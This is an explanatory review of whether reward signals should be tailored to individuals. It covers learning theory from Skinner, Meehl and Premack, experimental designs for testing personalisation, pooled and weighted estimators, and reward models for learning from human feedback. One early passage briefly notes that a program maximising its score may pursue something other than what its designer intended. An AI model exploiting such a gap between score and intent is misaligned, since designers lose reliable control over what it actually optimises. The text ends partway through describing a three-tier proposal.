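# Should Reward Signals Be Tailored to Each Person? The Evidence for and Against Personalised Reinforcement

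## What a reward is, and three ways it can differ between people

Personalised reinforcement is the practice of fitting rewards to each person. The rewards are mostly small social ones, such as praise, hints, gestures and ratings. Tutoring programs and robots use them to help people learn, and people use them to train machines, including the language models behind chatbots. Some researchers hold that the value and meaning of these rewards vary so much between people that each person needs their own. Others hold that one shared reward signal does nearly as well and is easier to learn and to check.

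Roy, Kieson and colleagues (2019), in *Mutual Reinforcement Learning*, built a tutor of this kind, in which a humanoid robot called Baxter teaches a person to rebuild a pattern of marked blocks. When the person puts a block in the wrong place, the robot shows a sad face and may say, "Sorry dear, don't worry. You can do it". One learner who hears this might try harder and soon get the pattern right. Another might ignore it, and would have done better if simply told that the block was wrong. Whether the robot rewarded both learners depends on the meaning of "reward", a word that psychologists and computer scientists use differently.

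### Two senses of reward

Behavioural psychologists call a consequence a reinforcer if it makes the behaviour it follows more frequent. B. F. Skinner gave the classic account in a passage reprinted as *Empirical Law from Science and Human Behavior*. On this account, the only way to tell whether something like praise or food is a reinforcer is to test it. An experimenter counts how often a person does something, arranges for the event to follow it, and counts again. If the behaviour becomes more frequent, the event is a reinforcer for that person under those conditions. Skinner denied that this was circular. He argued that classifying an event by its measured effect is legitimate, and that the reasoning becomes circular only if someone then explains the effect by saying that the event is reinforcing.

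He also warned against two shortcuts for finding out what reinforces other people. One is to guess from what reinforces ourselves, which works only as far as they resemble us. The other is to ask them, which is unreliable because people may not notice the link between a consequence and their own behaviour.

Praise, attention, a smile or a pat can be a social reinforcer, one that another person or a robot supplies by interacting. By Skinner's test, "you can do it" is a social reinforcer for the first learner if that learner then tries more often, but it is not one for the second. In the tutoring case, however, Baxter speaks after a mistake, whereas a reinforcer strengthens the behaviour that came before it. An observer can count the corrections that follow, but a hint can lead to a correction without reinforcement, by showing the learner where to look.

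In machine learning a reward is a number. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, describes the standard arrangement. A learning program, the agent, observes the state of its environment and acts. Another component, the critic, returns a score at each step. The agent adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total score it expects to collect, usually with later scores counting for less:

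G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the next score, R₂ the one after it, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly future scores lose weight. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, explains that the designer chooses the scoring rule to encourage the behaviour they want. For example, to get a robot to leave a maze quickly, a designer can set the reward at −1 for every step inside, so that the shortest route earns the highest total.

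The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) sets out the conditions that a set of goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold.

The two senses of reward differ in whether someone chooses what counts as a reward. Whether praise reinforces a particular child is a fact about the child that someone has to discover, whereas a program's designer decides whether +1 is a reward for it. Barto observes that the mathematical theory takes this signal as given and leaves aside where it comes from. A person can be indifferent to a reward that everyone expected to work, while a program built to maximise its score cannot be, though the score can measure something other than what the designer intended.

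A reward signal is the number or message that a learner, human or machine, receives as a sign of how well it did. The robot tutor that Roy and colleagues built uses both. Its encouragement is a message to the person, and the person's next move, right or wrong, is the score from which the robot learns which encouragement to use.

### Learning from human feedback

For many tasks, such as driving well or answering a question helpfully, nobody can write a rule that produces the right scores. Learning from human feedback replaces the hand-written rule with people's judgements. *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (Lindner and El-Assady, 2022) describes the main forms of feedback. A person can demonstrate the task, rate what the machine did as good or bad, or pick the better of two attempts, which is often easier than giving an absolute rating. Developers often use the judgements to train a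 second program, the reward model, which predicts how highly a person would rate an output. The machine then practises with scores from the reward model, which can supply them far faster than any human.

People who give feedback are called trainers, and every method that learns from their feedback needs an assumption about how their answers relate to what they think. Lindner and El-Assady report that the usual assumption is that people are noisy but unbiased, meaning that they make mistakes but the mistakes don't lean in any direction. Developers who pool many people's answers into one reward model in effect also assume that all of these people judge by the same standard.

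### Three separate claims

"Rewards differ between people" can mean three things, and writers on the subject often run them together.

Learners may differ in what reinforces them. Roy and colleagues make the strong claim that a reward can have high value for one individual and none for another, so the teacher must tailor it. Skinner wrote of "extensive differences between individuals", which he traced more to each person's history than to inheritance. Evidence for such differences has to come from behaviour. An experimenter supplies the consequence, withholds it, and watches whether the behaviour comes and goes with it.

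People may also differ in what they mean by the feedback they give when training a machine. One trainer says "good" to any honest attempt while another saves it for a finished job, so the same word carries different information. Silence is ambiguous too. Akalin and Loutfi (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, report that human trainers tend to reward more than they punish, and that they give less feedback as training goes on because they get bored or tired. A robot that adds up its rewards will then get a lower total for work that is no worse. These are general tendencies, and they do not show that individual trainers differ. Lindner and El-Assady do argue that feedback is personal. They think a user's conscientiousness is likely to affect how they evaluate a machine, and they expect experts and novices to be reliable about different things. But theirs is a position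 paper, and it lists the influence of personality as an open question.

People also differ in what they want a system to do. One user wants a two-line answer and another wants the full reasoning. Even if both used a rating scale in the same way and responded to the same praise when learning something themselves, the same answer would not suit them both.

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others, and each calls for a different remedy. If learners respond to different consequences, the tutor should change what it delivers. If trainers use the same words differently, developers can try to translate each person's feedback onto a common scale, after which a single reward model may serve everybody. If users want different things, translation doesn't help, and the system needs different targets or a compromise. What people like is also not always what reinforces them, though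 the two are easily confused. For example, a learner may give warm encouragement the top rating in a questionnaire and go on making as many mistakes as before.

### When a difference calls for tailoring

People can differ in one of these ways without needing different signals. Tailoring changes the best choice only where there is a crossover, meaning that one signal works best for some people and another works best for others. The table below gives invented figures for how many mistakes out of ten two learners, Ana and Ben, each correct at the next attempt.

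| Case | Learner | No signal | Encouragement | Error notice | Best signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a crossover | Ana | 4 | 8 | 5 | Encouragement |
| With a crossover | Ben | 1 | 2 | 6 | Error notice |
| Without a crossover | Ana | 4 | 6 | 9 | Error notice |
| Without a crossover | Ben | 1 | 2 | 4 | Error notice |

In the case without a crossover, Ana does better than Ben under every condition, and each signal helps her more than it helps him. A researcher could correctly report large individual differences. But the error notice is the best signal for both, so a tutor would lose nothing by giving it to everyone.

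The same reasoning applies to people who rate a machine's work. Suppose one user scores a full answer 9 and a short answer 7, while another scores them 6 and 2. Their scores differ, but both prefer the full answer, so a shared reward model that ranks it higher serves them both. Distinguishing between the users improves the system only if they rank the answers in opposite orders.

Education researchers reached this standard through a long argument over learning styles, the idea that some pupils learn best from pictures, say, and others from words. *Learning Styles*, a 2008 review by the psychologist Hal Pashler and colleagues, set out the requirements for a convincing experiment. Researchers must sort learners into groups, randomly assign the members of each group to different teaching methods, give everyone the same final test, and show that the best method differs between the groups. The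 cognitive scientist Daniel Willingham explains why in *Does Tailoring Instruction to “Learning Styles” Help Students Learn?*, a column for the American Federation of Teachers. If "visualizers" remember pictures better than "verbalizers" do, they may just have better memories, so researchers have to give both groups both kinds of material.

### What to compare a tailored signal with

An experiment on tailoring needs more than a control group that receives nothing. Averaging the figures for Ana and Ben shows why.

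| Case | No signal | Even random mix | Best shared signal | Tailored signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a crossover | 2.5 | 5.25 | 5.5 | 7 |
| Without a crossover | 2.5 | 5.25 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

The last column assumes a tutor that already knows each learner's best signal; a tutor still working that out would start near the random mix. The tailored signal beats no signal by a wide margin in both cases, even the one where tailoring adds nothing. Argyle et al. (2025) saw this pattern in political persuasion. All four AI persuasion strategies they tested shifted attitudes relative to a control group, but they found no evidence that customising the message to the reader was much more persuasive than a single generic message.

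Randomly varied signals make a better comparison, because a tutor that adapts also varies its signals, and variety alone may hold a learner's attention. Roy and colleagues made their algorithm keep exploring partly to break the monotony of the task. But without a crossover, the tailored signal still beats an even random mix by 6.5 to 5.25, only because the tutor has learned to use the error notice, which is better for everybody. An experiment with no-signal, random and tailored groups, the design Roy and colleagues used, cannot distinguish real tailoring from finding one signal that is better for everybody.

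Imai and Li (2019), in *Experimental Evaluation of Individualized Treatment Rules*, propose a stricter random baseline. It hands out each option in the same proportion as the tailored rule does, but to people picked at random. For a choice between treating someone and not treating them, their measure is

τ = E[Y(f) − p·Y(1) − (1 − p)·Y(0)]

where Y(f) is a person's outcome when the rule f decides, Y(1) and Y(0) are the outcomes with and without treatment, p is the share of people whom the rule treats, and E is the average over the population. They illustrate the need for it with a rule that treats 80% of people and a rule that treats 20%. The 80% rule has the higher average outcome, yet it does worse than treating a random 80% would. The 20% rule does better than treating a random 20%. The 80% rule looked good because the treatment helps on average and the rule gave out more of it.

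This baseline gives the correct result for Ana and Ben when there is no crossover. The tailored tutor and its random counterpart both give Ana and Ben the error notice, so the difference between the tutors is zero.

A personalised rule can beat a random split and still do worse than the best shared signal. Suppose there is no crossover, so Ana and Ben both do better with the error notice than with encouragement. If a tutor gives Ana the notice and Ben the encouragement, the average is 5.5. That beats the 5.25 from a random half-and-half split, because Ana gains more from the notice than Ben does, but giving both of them the notice would produce 6.5. Such a rule makes sense when the better option is scarce or expensive, and Imai and Li extend their measure to fixed budgets for that situation. Kind words and error notices cost almost nothing, so for most reward signals the important comparison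 is with the best shared option.

Chance can also produce an apparent crossover. If two learners respond equally well to both signals, a few noisy trials will make a different signal look better for each of them about half the time. A crossover therefore has to appear again in new trials, separate from those used to pick each person's best signal.

A trial of political advertising described by MIT News met all of these requirements. The researchers tested their messages in a first phase. In the second, they assigned more than 5,000 participants to a control group, the message that had performed best in the first phase, a random message, or a message chosen for them by a model trained on the first-phase data. The targeted messages worked best. Matching on a single attribute, such as party affiliation, could be 70 percent more effective than showing everyone the best single advertisement, but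 matching on several attributes added nothing. The gain therefore came from sorting people into a few broad groups rather than fitting a message to each individual.

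## The argument that reward value depends on the individual

Roy and colleagues conclude that "the reward must therefore be tailored to each individual" because, on their reading of learning theory, the value of a reward is subjective. They argue that a robot that teaches people should choose rewards to suit each person, just as animal trainers have to choose rewards that suit the species and the individual animal. They also note that robots that used social encouragement in earlier work had shown only modest results, which led some researchers to recommend a more individual approach.

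They cite no source for the claim about learning theory itself. That theory has a long literature, and much of it favours them.

### How praise gains its value

The case for tailoring is strongest for rewards such as praise, because people have to learn to respond to words like "well done". In a chapter of *Science and Human Behavior*, which the B. F. Skinner Foundation (2014) has published online, Skinner explained how this learning happens. If an experimenter turns on a light each time a hungry pigeon gets food, the light becomes a conditioned reinforcer, one that works only because of what has accompanied it in the past. The experimenter can then train the pigeon with the light alone. The more often food has followed the light, the stronger the effect, but the food has to come soon after the light, and the effect fades quickly once the food stops.

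Skinner thought that approval works in the same way. People mostly reward behaviour they approve of, so a smile or "That's right" tends to come before other good things and becomes reinforcing itself. A learner whose teachers followed praise with help and privileges should therefore work for praise, but one who mostly heard praise just before being given more work may not. Skinner added that events that become reinforcing this way are unlikely to share any visible feature, so a tutor cannot tell from the wording of praise alone which learners it will motivate.

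A cue can also keep its learned value after the reward it signalled has lost its own. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026), a review of how people and animals come to value things, describes a 2005 experiment by Parkinson and colleagues. They paired a cue with sugar water, and later gave rats the sugar water together with a chemical that causes sickness. The rats still pressed a lever to get the cue, although the sugar water was no longer worth having. If people are similar, a learner's response to praise may reflect circumstances that ended years ago.

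Skinner's account also gives a reason to expect people to value praise similarly. He used the term "generalised reinforcer" for a conditioned reinforcer that has come before many different rewards. Money, the standard example, works whether a person is hungry, cold or bored, because it can buy something for each condition. Skinner put attention, approval and affection in the same class. Nearly every child gets food, comfort and help from people who are paying attention, and so has the kind of history that makes attention valuable.

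Inheritance may also limit how much reward value differs between people. Rigoli reports that in every culture researchers have studied, very young children seek bonding and joint attention with adults. He argues that experience can change the value of an innate reward dramatically but is unlikely to erase it. Roy and colleagues write, in the same passage as their claim about tailoring, that social signals have high value for almost every human. If so, few learners should be indifferent to all encouragement, and the disagreement is mostly about which kind suits whom.

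Some learners who seem indifferent may have missed the signal. Skinner observed that attention and approval are hard for both scientists and recipients to see, and that behaviour stays weak or comes at the wrong time when people cannot tell whether they have won approval. A tutor could fix this by making its approval clearer to everyone.

### Meehl and the standard rat

If a reinforcer is whatever increased one learner's behaviour in one test, the concept seems to have no use outside that test. Critics complained that "he learns because he was reinforced" then means only "he learns because he learns". Meehl (1950), in *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect*, answered that a reinforcer found in one situation normally works in others, and that this is an empirical finding that could have been false.

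Meehl imagined a Martian scientist watching a rat in a T-shaped maze. After some practice, the rat turns right nearly every time. A right turn brings it closer to a green wall, slightly nearer the North Pole, into a box of knotty wood and up to a cup of sunflower seeds. The Martian changes these things one at a time and finds that only the seeds matter. Seeds also get rats to press levers, pull chains and roll marbles. If every reinforcer the Martian tests also works for other responses, he can state a general law that whatever strengthens one learnable response will strengthen the others. Meehl called this the Weak Law of Effect. A stimulus that strengthened one learnable response but not another would count against it.

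If the law holds, a tutor can reuse rewards, so praise that gets a pupil to practise spelling should also get that pupil to practise sums. Meehl also wrote that researchers need not start again with each new member of a species. He expected any non-toxic food containing sugar to work as a reinforcer "from rat to man".

But Meehl's argument gives much less support to the claim that a reinforcer for one person will work for another than to the claim that a reinforcer in one task will work in another. His Martian studies a "standard rat", and Meehl deliberately left out individual differences and accidents of personal history as refinements to add later. He acknowledged that, because of heredity and biography, psychologists need more facts before they can say whether something will reinforce a particular organism. Sugar is also an easy case, because its value depends little on learning, whereas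 the value of praise depends heavily on learning if Skinner was right about approval.

### Premack and relative preference

David Premack denied that a reinforcer has a fixed value, even for one individual. In *Toward Empirical Behavior Laws* (1959), he proposed that an activity will reinforce any other activity that the individual does less often when free to do either. He tested this on a Cebus monkey. Given one device at a time, the monkey opened a small door about 100 times in a session and pressed a lever about 50 times. Lever presses rose to about 120 when the monkey had to press the lever to unlock the door, but door openings did not rise when it had to open the door to unlock the lever.

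The monkey also reached into an empty bin, but only about 20 times a session. By Premack's rule, the lever should reinforce reaching into the bin, even though it did not reinforce opening the door. Premack had not yet tested this. If the rule is right, we can't say whether something is a reinforcer without specifying which behaviour it is supposed to reinforce.

Premack then showed that children differ in the same respect. He gave a whole public-school class of 33 first-graders 15 minutes with a pinball machine and a dispenser that supplied chocolate one piece at a time. Of these children, 61% played more often than they ate, and the other 39% ate at least as often as they played. Three or four days later, he required half of each group to do one activity before they could do the other, and gave the rest free access to the activity they preferred.

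| Children's preference | What Premack measured | Average increase when it was the price of the preferred activity | Average increase when the preferred activity was free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinball | Pieces of chocolate eaten | 25.5 | 5 |
| Chocolate | Plays on the pinball machine | 9.4 | 2 |

One child, who ate 81 more pieces than before, raised the average to 25.5, but the medians, 19 against 4, differ in the same direction. The children also needed prompting. If a child ignored the less preferred activity for three minutes, the experimenter reminded them that there were two games, and then hinted at what to try. Even so, the results are good evidence that eating the same chocolate can be a reward for one child and something another child does to earn a reward.

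Premack's results do not quite show a crossover, because he increased eating in one group and playing in the other, whereas a teacher wants to increase the same activity, such as doing sums, in every child. If all the children like both pinball and chocolate better than sums, Premack's rule implies that either reward will get any of them to do more sums. Premack expected a more frequent activity to have a larger effect, so each child should do the most sums for their own favourite, but either reward would still work for the whole class.

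Shared rewards of this kind have worked in practice. *Reinforcement in Applied Settings* (Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan, 1991), a review of ways to predict what will reinforce behaviour, cites a summer camp where boys aged 10 to 12 had to brush their teeth before they could swim. The rule greatly increased toothbrushing, which shows that useful reinforcement is possible without tailoring. However, a group result can hide a boy who disliked swimming, and it cannot show whether a reward chosen for each boy would have worked better.

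### Response deprivation

Premack's rule turned out to be incomplete. In their first experiment, Eisenberger, Karpman and Trattner (1967), in *What Is the Necessary and Sufficient Condition for Reinforcement*, found that a preferred activity reinforced a less preferred one only when they held the preferred activity below the level that subjects chose when free. In 1974 William Timberlake and James Allison developed this idea into the theory of response deprivation. According to the theory, a reward works if a person who carried on as usual would get less of the rewarding activity than they would freely choose. Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan give the condition as a comparison of two ratios, which in slightly simpler notation is

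I/C > O₁/O₂

Here I is the amount of the target activity that the rule requires, and C is the amount of the rewarding activity allowed in return. O₁ and O₂ are the amounts of the target and rewarding activities, respectively, that the person chooses in a free period.

In an invented example, Mia spends 10 minutes of a free hour on sums and 20 minutes talking to friends, while Leah spends 30 minutes on sums and 10 minutes talking. Their teacher then allows them one minute of talk for each minute of sums. Mia's usual 10 minutes of sums would now earn her only 10 minutes of talk, half her usual amount, so she should do more sums to regain some of it. In the formula, the required ratio of sums to talk, 1/1, is greater than her usual ratio, 10/20. Leah's usual 30 minutes of sums would earn her 30 minutes of talk, three times her usual amount. The required ratio is less than her usual 30/10, so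 the rule doesn't restrict her talking and gives her no reason to do more sums. If the teacher forced her to use all the talk she earned, the theory predicts that she would do fewer sums.

A teacher who saw only the results might decide that talk is a reward for Mia but not for Leah, and look for something else to offer Leah. Requiring Leah to do more to earn the same amount of talk would also work, as the last column shows.

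| Child | Free sums | Free talk | Talk earned by usual sums at 1 minute per minute | Talk earned by usual sums at 1 minute per 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | 10 min | 20 min | 10 min (10 short) | 2 min (18 short) |
| Leah | 30 min | 10 min | 30 min (none short) | 6 min (4 short) |

When the rule requires more sums for each minute of talk, both girls fall short of the talk they want, so one shared rule should get both to do more sums. It may still be a poor rule for Mia, who would need to do 100 minutes of sums to get her usual 20 minutes of talk. The formula gives the direction of the change but not its size. On this theory, two learners who differ may need different work requirements for the same reward, rather than different rewards.

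Experiments with children support the theory over Premack's rule. Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan describe a 1980 study by Konarski and colleagues, in which schoolchildren coloured much more than they did arithmetic. When the researchers restricted arithmetic and made access to it depend on colouring, the children coloured even more. In a 1985 study of special education pupils, the same team made arithmetic and writing each reinforce the other just by changing the terms of the exchange. Knowing which activity a child prefers is therefore not enough to predict what will work as a reward.

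These ideas are harder to apply to a tutor's encouragement. A researcher can measure how much a child talks or colours when free to do so, but learners cannot choose how often they hear "You can do it", so there is no free level to measure. Baxter's encouragement also follows mistakes, so learners do not earn it by getting things right. Baxter does smile after a correction, but the smile is not among the four kinds of message that Roy and colleagues programmed the robot to choose between.

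### Changes within one person

The value of a reward also changes within hours, because of events that behaviour analysts call motivating operations. *Analyzing motivating functions of consumer behavior* defines these as events that alter how well a consequence reinforces behaviour and how likely people are to do whatever is related to it. Going without water makes water an effective reward, and a long drink cancels the effect. Premack had little doubt that enough hunger would make his pinball players prefer eating chocolate, and so reverse which activity reinforced the other, but he did not test this.

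Repetition can weaken a reward even when the learner's needs have not changed. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* attributes this to habituation, a declining response to a repeated stimulus. For example, responding to turn on a light falls off within a session, and fullness cannot explain the decline. The paper's argument concerns sensory rewards, but a learner who hears "Sorry dear, don't worry" for the fifth time may well respond less than at first.

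Because approval is a generalised reinforcer, Skinner would have expected its value to depend less on a person's momentary state than the value of food does, but that doesn't mean it stays constant. Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan note that a toy that works for one child today may fail with another child, or with the same child tomorrow. They also warn against withholding approval for long periods to restore its value. A disruptive child deprived of the teacher's approval may become more aggressive, or may seek approval from classmates instead and stop caring about the teacher's.

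### From varying value to tailored rewards

Learning theory supports the premise that reward value depends on the individual, but the conclusion that rewards must be tailored needs two further facts: how large the differences are, and whether a tutor can detect them in time. A simple model makes the point about size precise. Suppose the value of a signal s to a person i at time t is

V = m(s) + p(i, s) + d(i, s, t)

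where m is the signal's average value across people, p is this person's lasting departure from the average, and d is a passing departure caused by tiredness, repetition or whatever else has just happened. Skinner's account of personal history is a reason to think that p is not zero, and motivating operations are a reason to think that d is not. Neither is enough to create a crossover. If an error notice leads to 7 corrections out of ten on average and encouragement leads to 4, encouragement is the better choice only for a learner whose own departures favour it by more than 3.

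The classic experiments used seeds, levers, chocolate and pinball, so they cannot be used to estimate p for praise, hints or a pat on the back. If social signals have high value for almost everyone, then m is high for social signals in general, but people may still rank particular signals in different orders.

Even where p is large, a tutor has to find it, and direct tests of behaviour can be slow. Premack gave his monkey five to ten 90-minute sessions with each device, or at least seven and a half hours per device, to establish how often it used the device when free to do so. By comparison, the sessions with Baxter lasted about 18 minutes on average.

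Premack needed only fifteen minutes of free choice to sort the first-graders by whether they preferred pinball or chocolate, so measuring preferences can be quick. But those children could try both as often as they liked, and the two are very different. A robot tutor's four kinds of encouragement are much more alike, and the tutor can try one only when the learner makes a mistake.

Psychologists who work with disabled children have found practical ways to search for individual rewards. Some researchers asked each child to rank possible rewards, and others recorded how readily severely disabled children approached each of 16 items. Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan, who mention both methods, object that long searches take time and can interfere with the behaviour the teacher wants to manage. They add that a record of someone's free choices holds only for the circumstances in which the researcher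 made it.

Behaviour can also lag behind changes in a reward's value. Rigoli describes a 1992 experiment in which Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for food and then let some of them eat their fill. When the lever no longer produced food, the full rats pressed it as often as the hungry ones. They stopped only after they had tasted the food again and found they did not want it. A tutor that relied on the learner's recent behaviour could likewise keep offering a reward that had lost its value.

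A fixed profile stores each learner's favourite signal and uses it from then on, so it captures p but ignores d, the changes within a person. An earlier version of Roy and colleagues' tutor used everything it had recorded since the start of the task, and they found that some people seemed to prefer more than one kind of encouragement. They suspected that preferences had shifted along the way, so they designed the later version to concentrate on the last three interactions with Baxter, or the last five in a second task based on the video game Tetris. But Baxter has four kinds of message, so three interactions cannot include a trial of each. A longer memory would give the tutor more evidence, but it would average over preferences that have since changed. A shared signal may not be the best one for every learner, but it is easier to choose well because a designer can use results from many learners.

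## The arguments for a shared signal and for partial tailoring

People who favour a shared signal can accept that the value of a reward varies from person to person. They argue that the differences are often too small, or take too long to measure, to be worth acting on. Li and Brunskill (2026), in *A Statistical Test for the Benefits of Personalizing Interventions*, explain that a personalised rule based on too little data can leave people worse off than giving everybody the same thing. In theory, a personalised rule never does worse, since it can include giving everybody the same thing. But designers have to learn the rule from limited data, and finding the best option for each kind of person generally takes much more data than finding the best single option.

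### Signals that help nearly everyone

Advocates of tailoring provide part of the case for a shared signal. Roy and colleagues attribute the high value of social signals to people's sensitivity to being included or excluded. They also chose Baxter's messages to suit their participants' species and culture before the robot adapted to anyone. They therefore did some of the fitting once for everybody, and left the robot to find any further benefit from individual differences.

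The further benefit of personalising can be zero even when people vary a good deal. Li and Brunskill reanalysed a trial in which patients with chronic major depression received the drug nefazodone, a form of psychotherapy, or both for 12 weeks. Earlier researchers had used 50 facts about each of 647 patients to build an individualised rule, which prescribed the combination for everyone. Li and Brunskill's own test also found no significant benefit from personalising. The same test did detect a benefit that they had created in job-training data from 10,214 people by altering the wages of one age group. The depression trial was much smaller, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

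The combination may also have done well because it contained both of the other treatments. A tutor can similarly put an error notice, a hint and a kind word in one message, although a long message might distract some learners.

Feedback also carries information that can help learners even if they find the robot irritating. For example, when a learner uses the wrong marker, one of Baxter's messages suggests trying the other side of the block before rejecting it. Baxter's plainest message only identifies a marker as right or wrong. Roy and colleagues included it because some people dislike encouragement and need only a correction.

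Their second experiment, with 31 Tetris players, is consistent with this argument. All seven of the program's messages contained a hint, such as advice to look at the upcoming blocks. Players who received random messages improved more than players who received none, and players who received tailored messages did no better than the random group. Roy and colleagues suggest that players used all the hints without distinguishing much between them. But each group had only 10 or 11 players, many of whom already knew the game. The experiment also cannot separate the effects of information and encouragement, because no group received encouragement without hints.

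The value of information also differs between people. A hint is useless to someone who already knows what it says, and being told "wrong" may be enough for someone who can work out the rest. However, a tutor can often tell from a mistake what the learner doesn't know, whereas it has to infer what the learner finds encouraging. The tutor can also follow the same rule for everyone, which is to give the hint that fits the mistake.

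### Pooling everyone's data

A simple calculation shows when pooling everyone's results works better than studying each learner alone. Suppose a tutor wants to know how well a signal works for one learner. True responses vary across people with variance T, and a single observation of one person has noise variance S, which includes passing moods as well as luck.

If the designer has data from very many people, the average is known almost exactly. Using it for everyone gives an expected squared error of T, because the only mistake is to ignore how each person departs from the average. Using n observations of one person gives an expected squared error of S/n. The personal estimate is therefore better only when

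n > S/T

If a typical observation is off by 1 (S = 1) and people typically differ from the average by 0.2 (T = 0.04), the tutor needs more than 25 observations of each signal. If people typically differ from the average by 0.5 (T = 0.25), the tutor needs more than 4.

For Baxter to try each of its four kinds of message that often, each learner would have to make more than 100 mistakes in the first case and more than 16 in the second. Learners who received tailored messages averaged about 6.6 mistakes during the teaching phases, fewer than two for each kind of message.

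Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, had far more data per person but still pooled it. Their app, Oralytics, prompts people at risk of dental disease to look after their teeth. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022) lists messages planned for the app, including brushing feedback, educational information, and chances to win a gift for oneself or a favourite charity. Twice a day for 70 days, an algorithm decided whether to send each participant a message, and sensors in an electric toothbrush recorded how well the person brushed. The researchers expected people to respond differently, but they judged 140 noisy decisions per person too few for individual learning. They therefore used a single reward model and updated it weekly with everyone's data.

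After the trial, the researchers used the records of 72 participants to build a simulation with a separate model of each person's brushing. They then ran the shared and individual versions of the algorithm 500 times each.

| Reward model | Average brushing score | Score at the 25th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| One shared by everyone | 69.72 | 43.05 |
| One for each person | 69.38 | 43.02 |

The averages differ by only about 0.5%, although that is too large to be simulation noise. The difference at the 25th percentile, which represents people who brushed poorly, could easily be chance. Pooling therefore did no harm in the simulation, but it helped only slightly. The algorithm chose only whether to send a message, so the comparison cannot show whether some people respond better to gifts and others to feedback.

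The shared model could still treat two people differently, because it took account of the time of day, each person's recent brushing, how many messages they had received lately and whether they had opened the app the day before.

### A weighted compromise

A designer can also combine the two estimates. Under the assumptions above, the best combination is

estimate = w × (the person's average) + (1 − w) × (everyone's average), where w = n/(n + S/T)

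The weight on the person's own data starts at zero and rises with each observation. It rises faster when people differ more or when observations are less noisy. The table gives the expected squared error, S/(n + S/T), for S = 1.

| Variance between people (T) | Observations of the person (n) | Error using everyone's average | Error using the person's average | Weight on the person (w) | Error of the combination |
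|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.034 |
| 0.04 | 25 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.020 |
| 0.04 | 100 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.008 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| 0.25 | 25 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.86 | 0.034 |
| 0.25 | 100 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.0096 |

The combination beats both of the simpler estimates in every row. Its advantage is greatest when those two are equally good, and even then it only halves the error. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning*, proved a related result for systems in which users' devices train a model together without sharing raw data. A standard shared method has the best possible worst-case guarantee if users differ by less than a certain threshold, and training a separate model for each user has it if they differ by more. The theorem is compatible with the table because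 it describes how errors scale and ignores constant factors such as a halving. In practice, a designer who picks the better of the two simple methods gets much of the available benefit.

In *IntelligentPooling*, Tomkins, Liao and colleagues (2020) built the weighted compromise into an algorithm that decides when a phone should suggest a walk. It gives each user the population's weights plus a personal deviation, and it keeps re-estimating from the data how much users differ. They tested it on simulated users based on an earlier trial with 41 sedentary adults. When the simulated users were alike, a fully shared model did very well. When they belonged to two groups that needed opposite treatment, the shared model sent suggestions to one group 49% of the time and to the other 46% of the time. Fully individual models could tell users apart but learned slowly. The compromise had 26% lower regret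 (the shortfall from always making the best choice) than the state-of-the-art method used for comparison.

A more accurate estimate improves the outcome only if it changes which signal the tutor chooses, and a poor estimate can lead the tutor to choose a worse one. Suppose a learner matches the averages in the earlier example, with 7 corrections out of 10 after an error notice and 4 out of 10 after encouragement. If the tutor tries each signal three times and keeps whichever did better, tossing a coin if they tie, it will settle on encouragement, the worse signal for this learner, about 23% of the time. A tutor that relied on the average would always choose the error notice for this learner.

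### Checking a signal against one standard

A single reward model is also easier to inspect. Its developers can test it on difficult cases, correct the faults they find, and know that the correction reaches every user. With a million individual models, they could examine only a sample. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* that existing tools for interpreting reward models assume one set of final weights for everyone. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, favour some personalisation of language models but acknowledge that shared defaults keep a model's outputs close to expected behaviour and steer it away from unsafe answers.

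Li and Brunskill add that personalised programmes are harder to run. They need more complicated software or training, for example when novice tutors must learn different strategies for different groups of students. Staff also may not carry out the programmes as intended. It is also easy to be misled about whether personalising works. When Li and Brunskill learned a rule from half of the depression data and tested it on the other half, 8 of 100 random splits showed a significant benefit. They think these results were probably false, but a researcher who made only one split could have published such a result.

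A shared signal can be easy to check and still be wrong. A fault in a shared model affects everyone, and an average score can look good even when the model serves one group badly. Developers have to look for such groups separately, which requires knowing something about who the users are.

### Positions between shared and individual signals

One compromise is to tailor by group. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) rejects separate reward models for each user because each person supplies few, noisy labels, which makes individual estimates "highly unstable". Its system uses everyone's data to learn how to represent situations, then learns a separate reward for each cluster of similar users.

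The error calculation shows that this is worthwhile when differences between groups account for much of T. Suppose T is 0.25 and those differences contribute 0.20 of that total. A good estimate of the group's average then has an error of only 0.05, and the tutor would need more than 20 observations of a person, rather than more than 4, before a purely personal estimate did better. If people vary mostly within groups, the group average is hardly better than everyone's average.

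A tutor also has to place each new person in a group, either from their behaviour, which takes time, or from facts such as age and nationality, which can lead to the wrong group for that individual. Kirk and colleagues warn that relying on such facts can become profiling, in which a system categorises people without their consent.

Another approach is to share the features of a reward across users and personalise only their weights. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) brings together several methods that do this. For example, developers could use everyone's data to learn how to measure the length, warmth and detail of an answer, and then learn three weights for each user. Someone who dislikes warmth would get a negative weight for it. This needs much less data per person than a separate reward model, but it cannot represent preferences that the shared features don't measure.

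Kirk and colleagues propose personal choice within common limits, an idea they developed from an earlier framework, *Personalisation within bounds* (2023). Their proposal has three tiers, and no lower tier may override a higher one.

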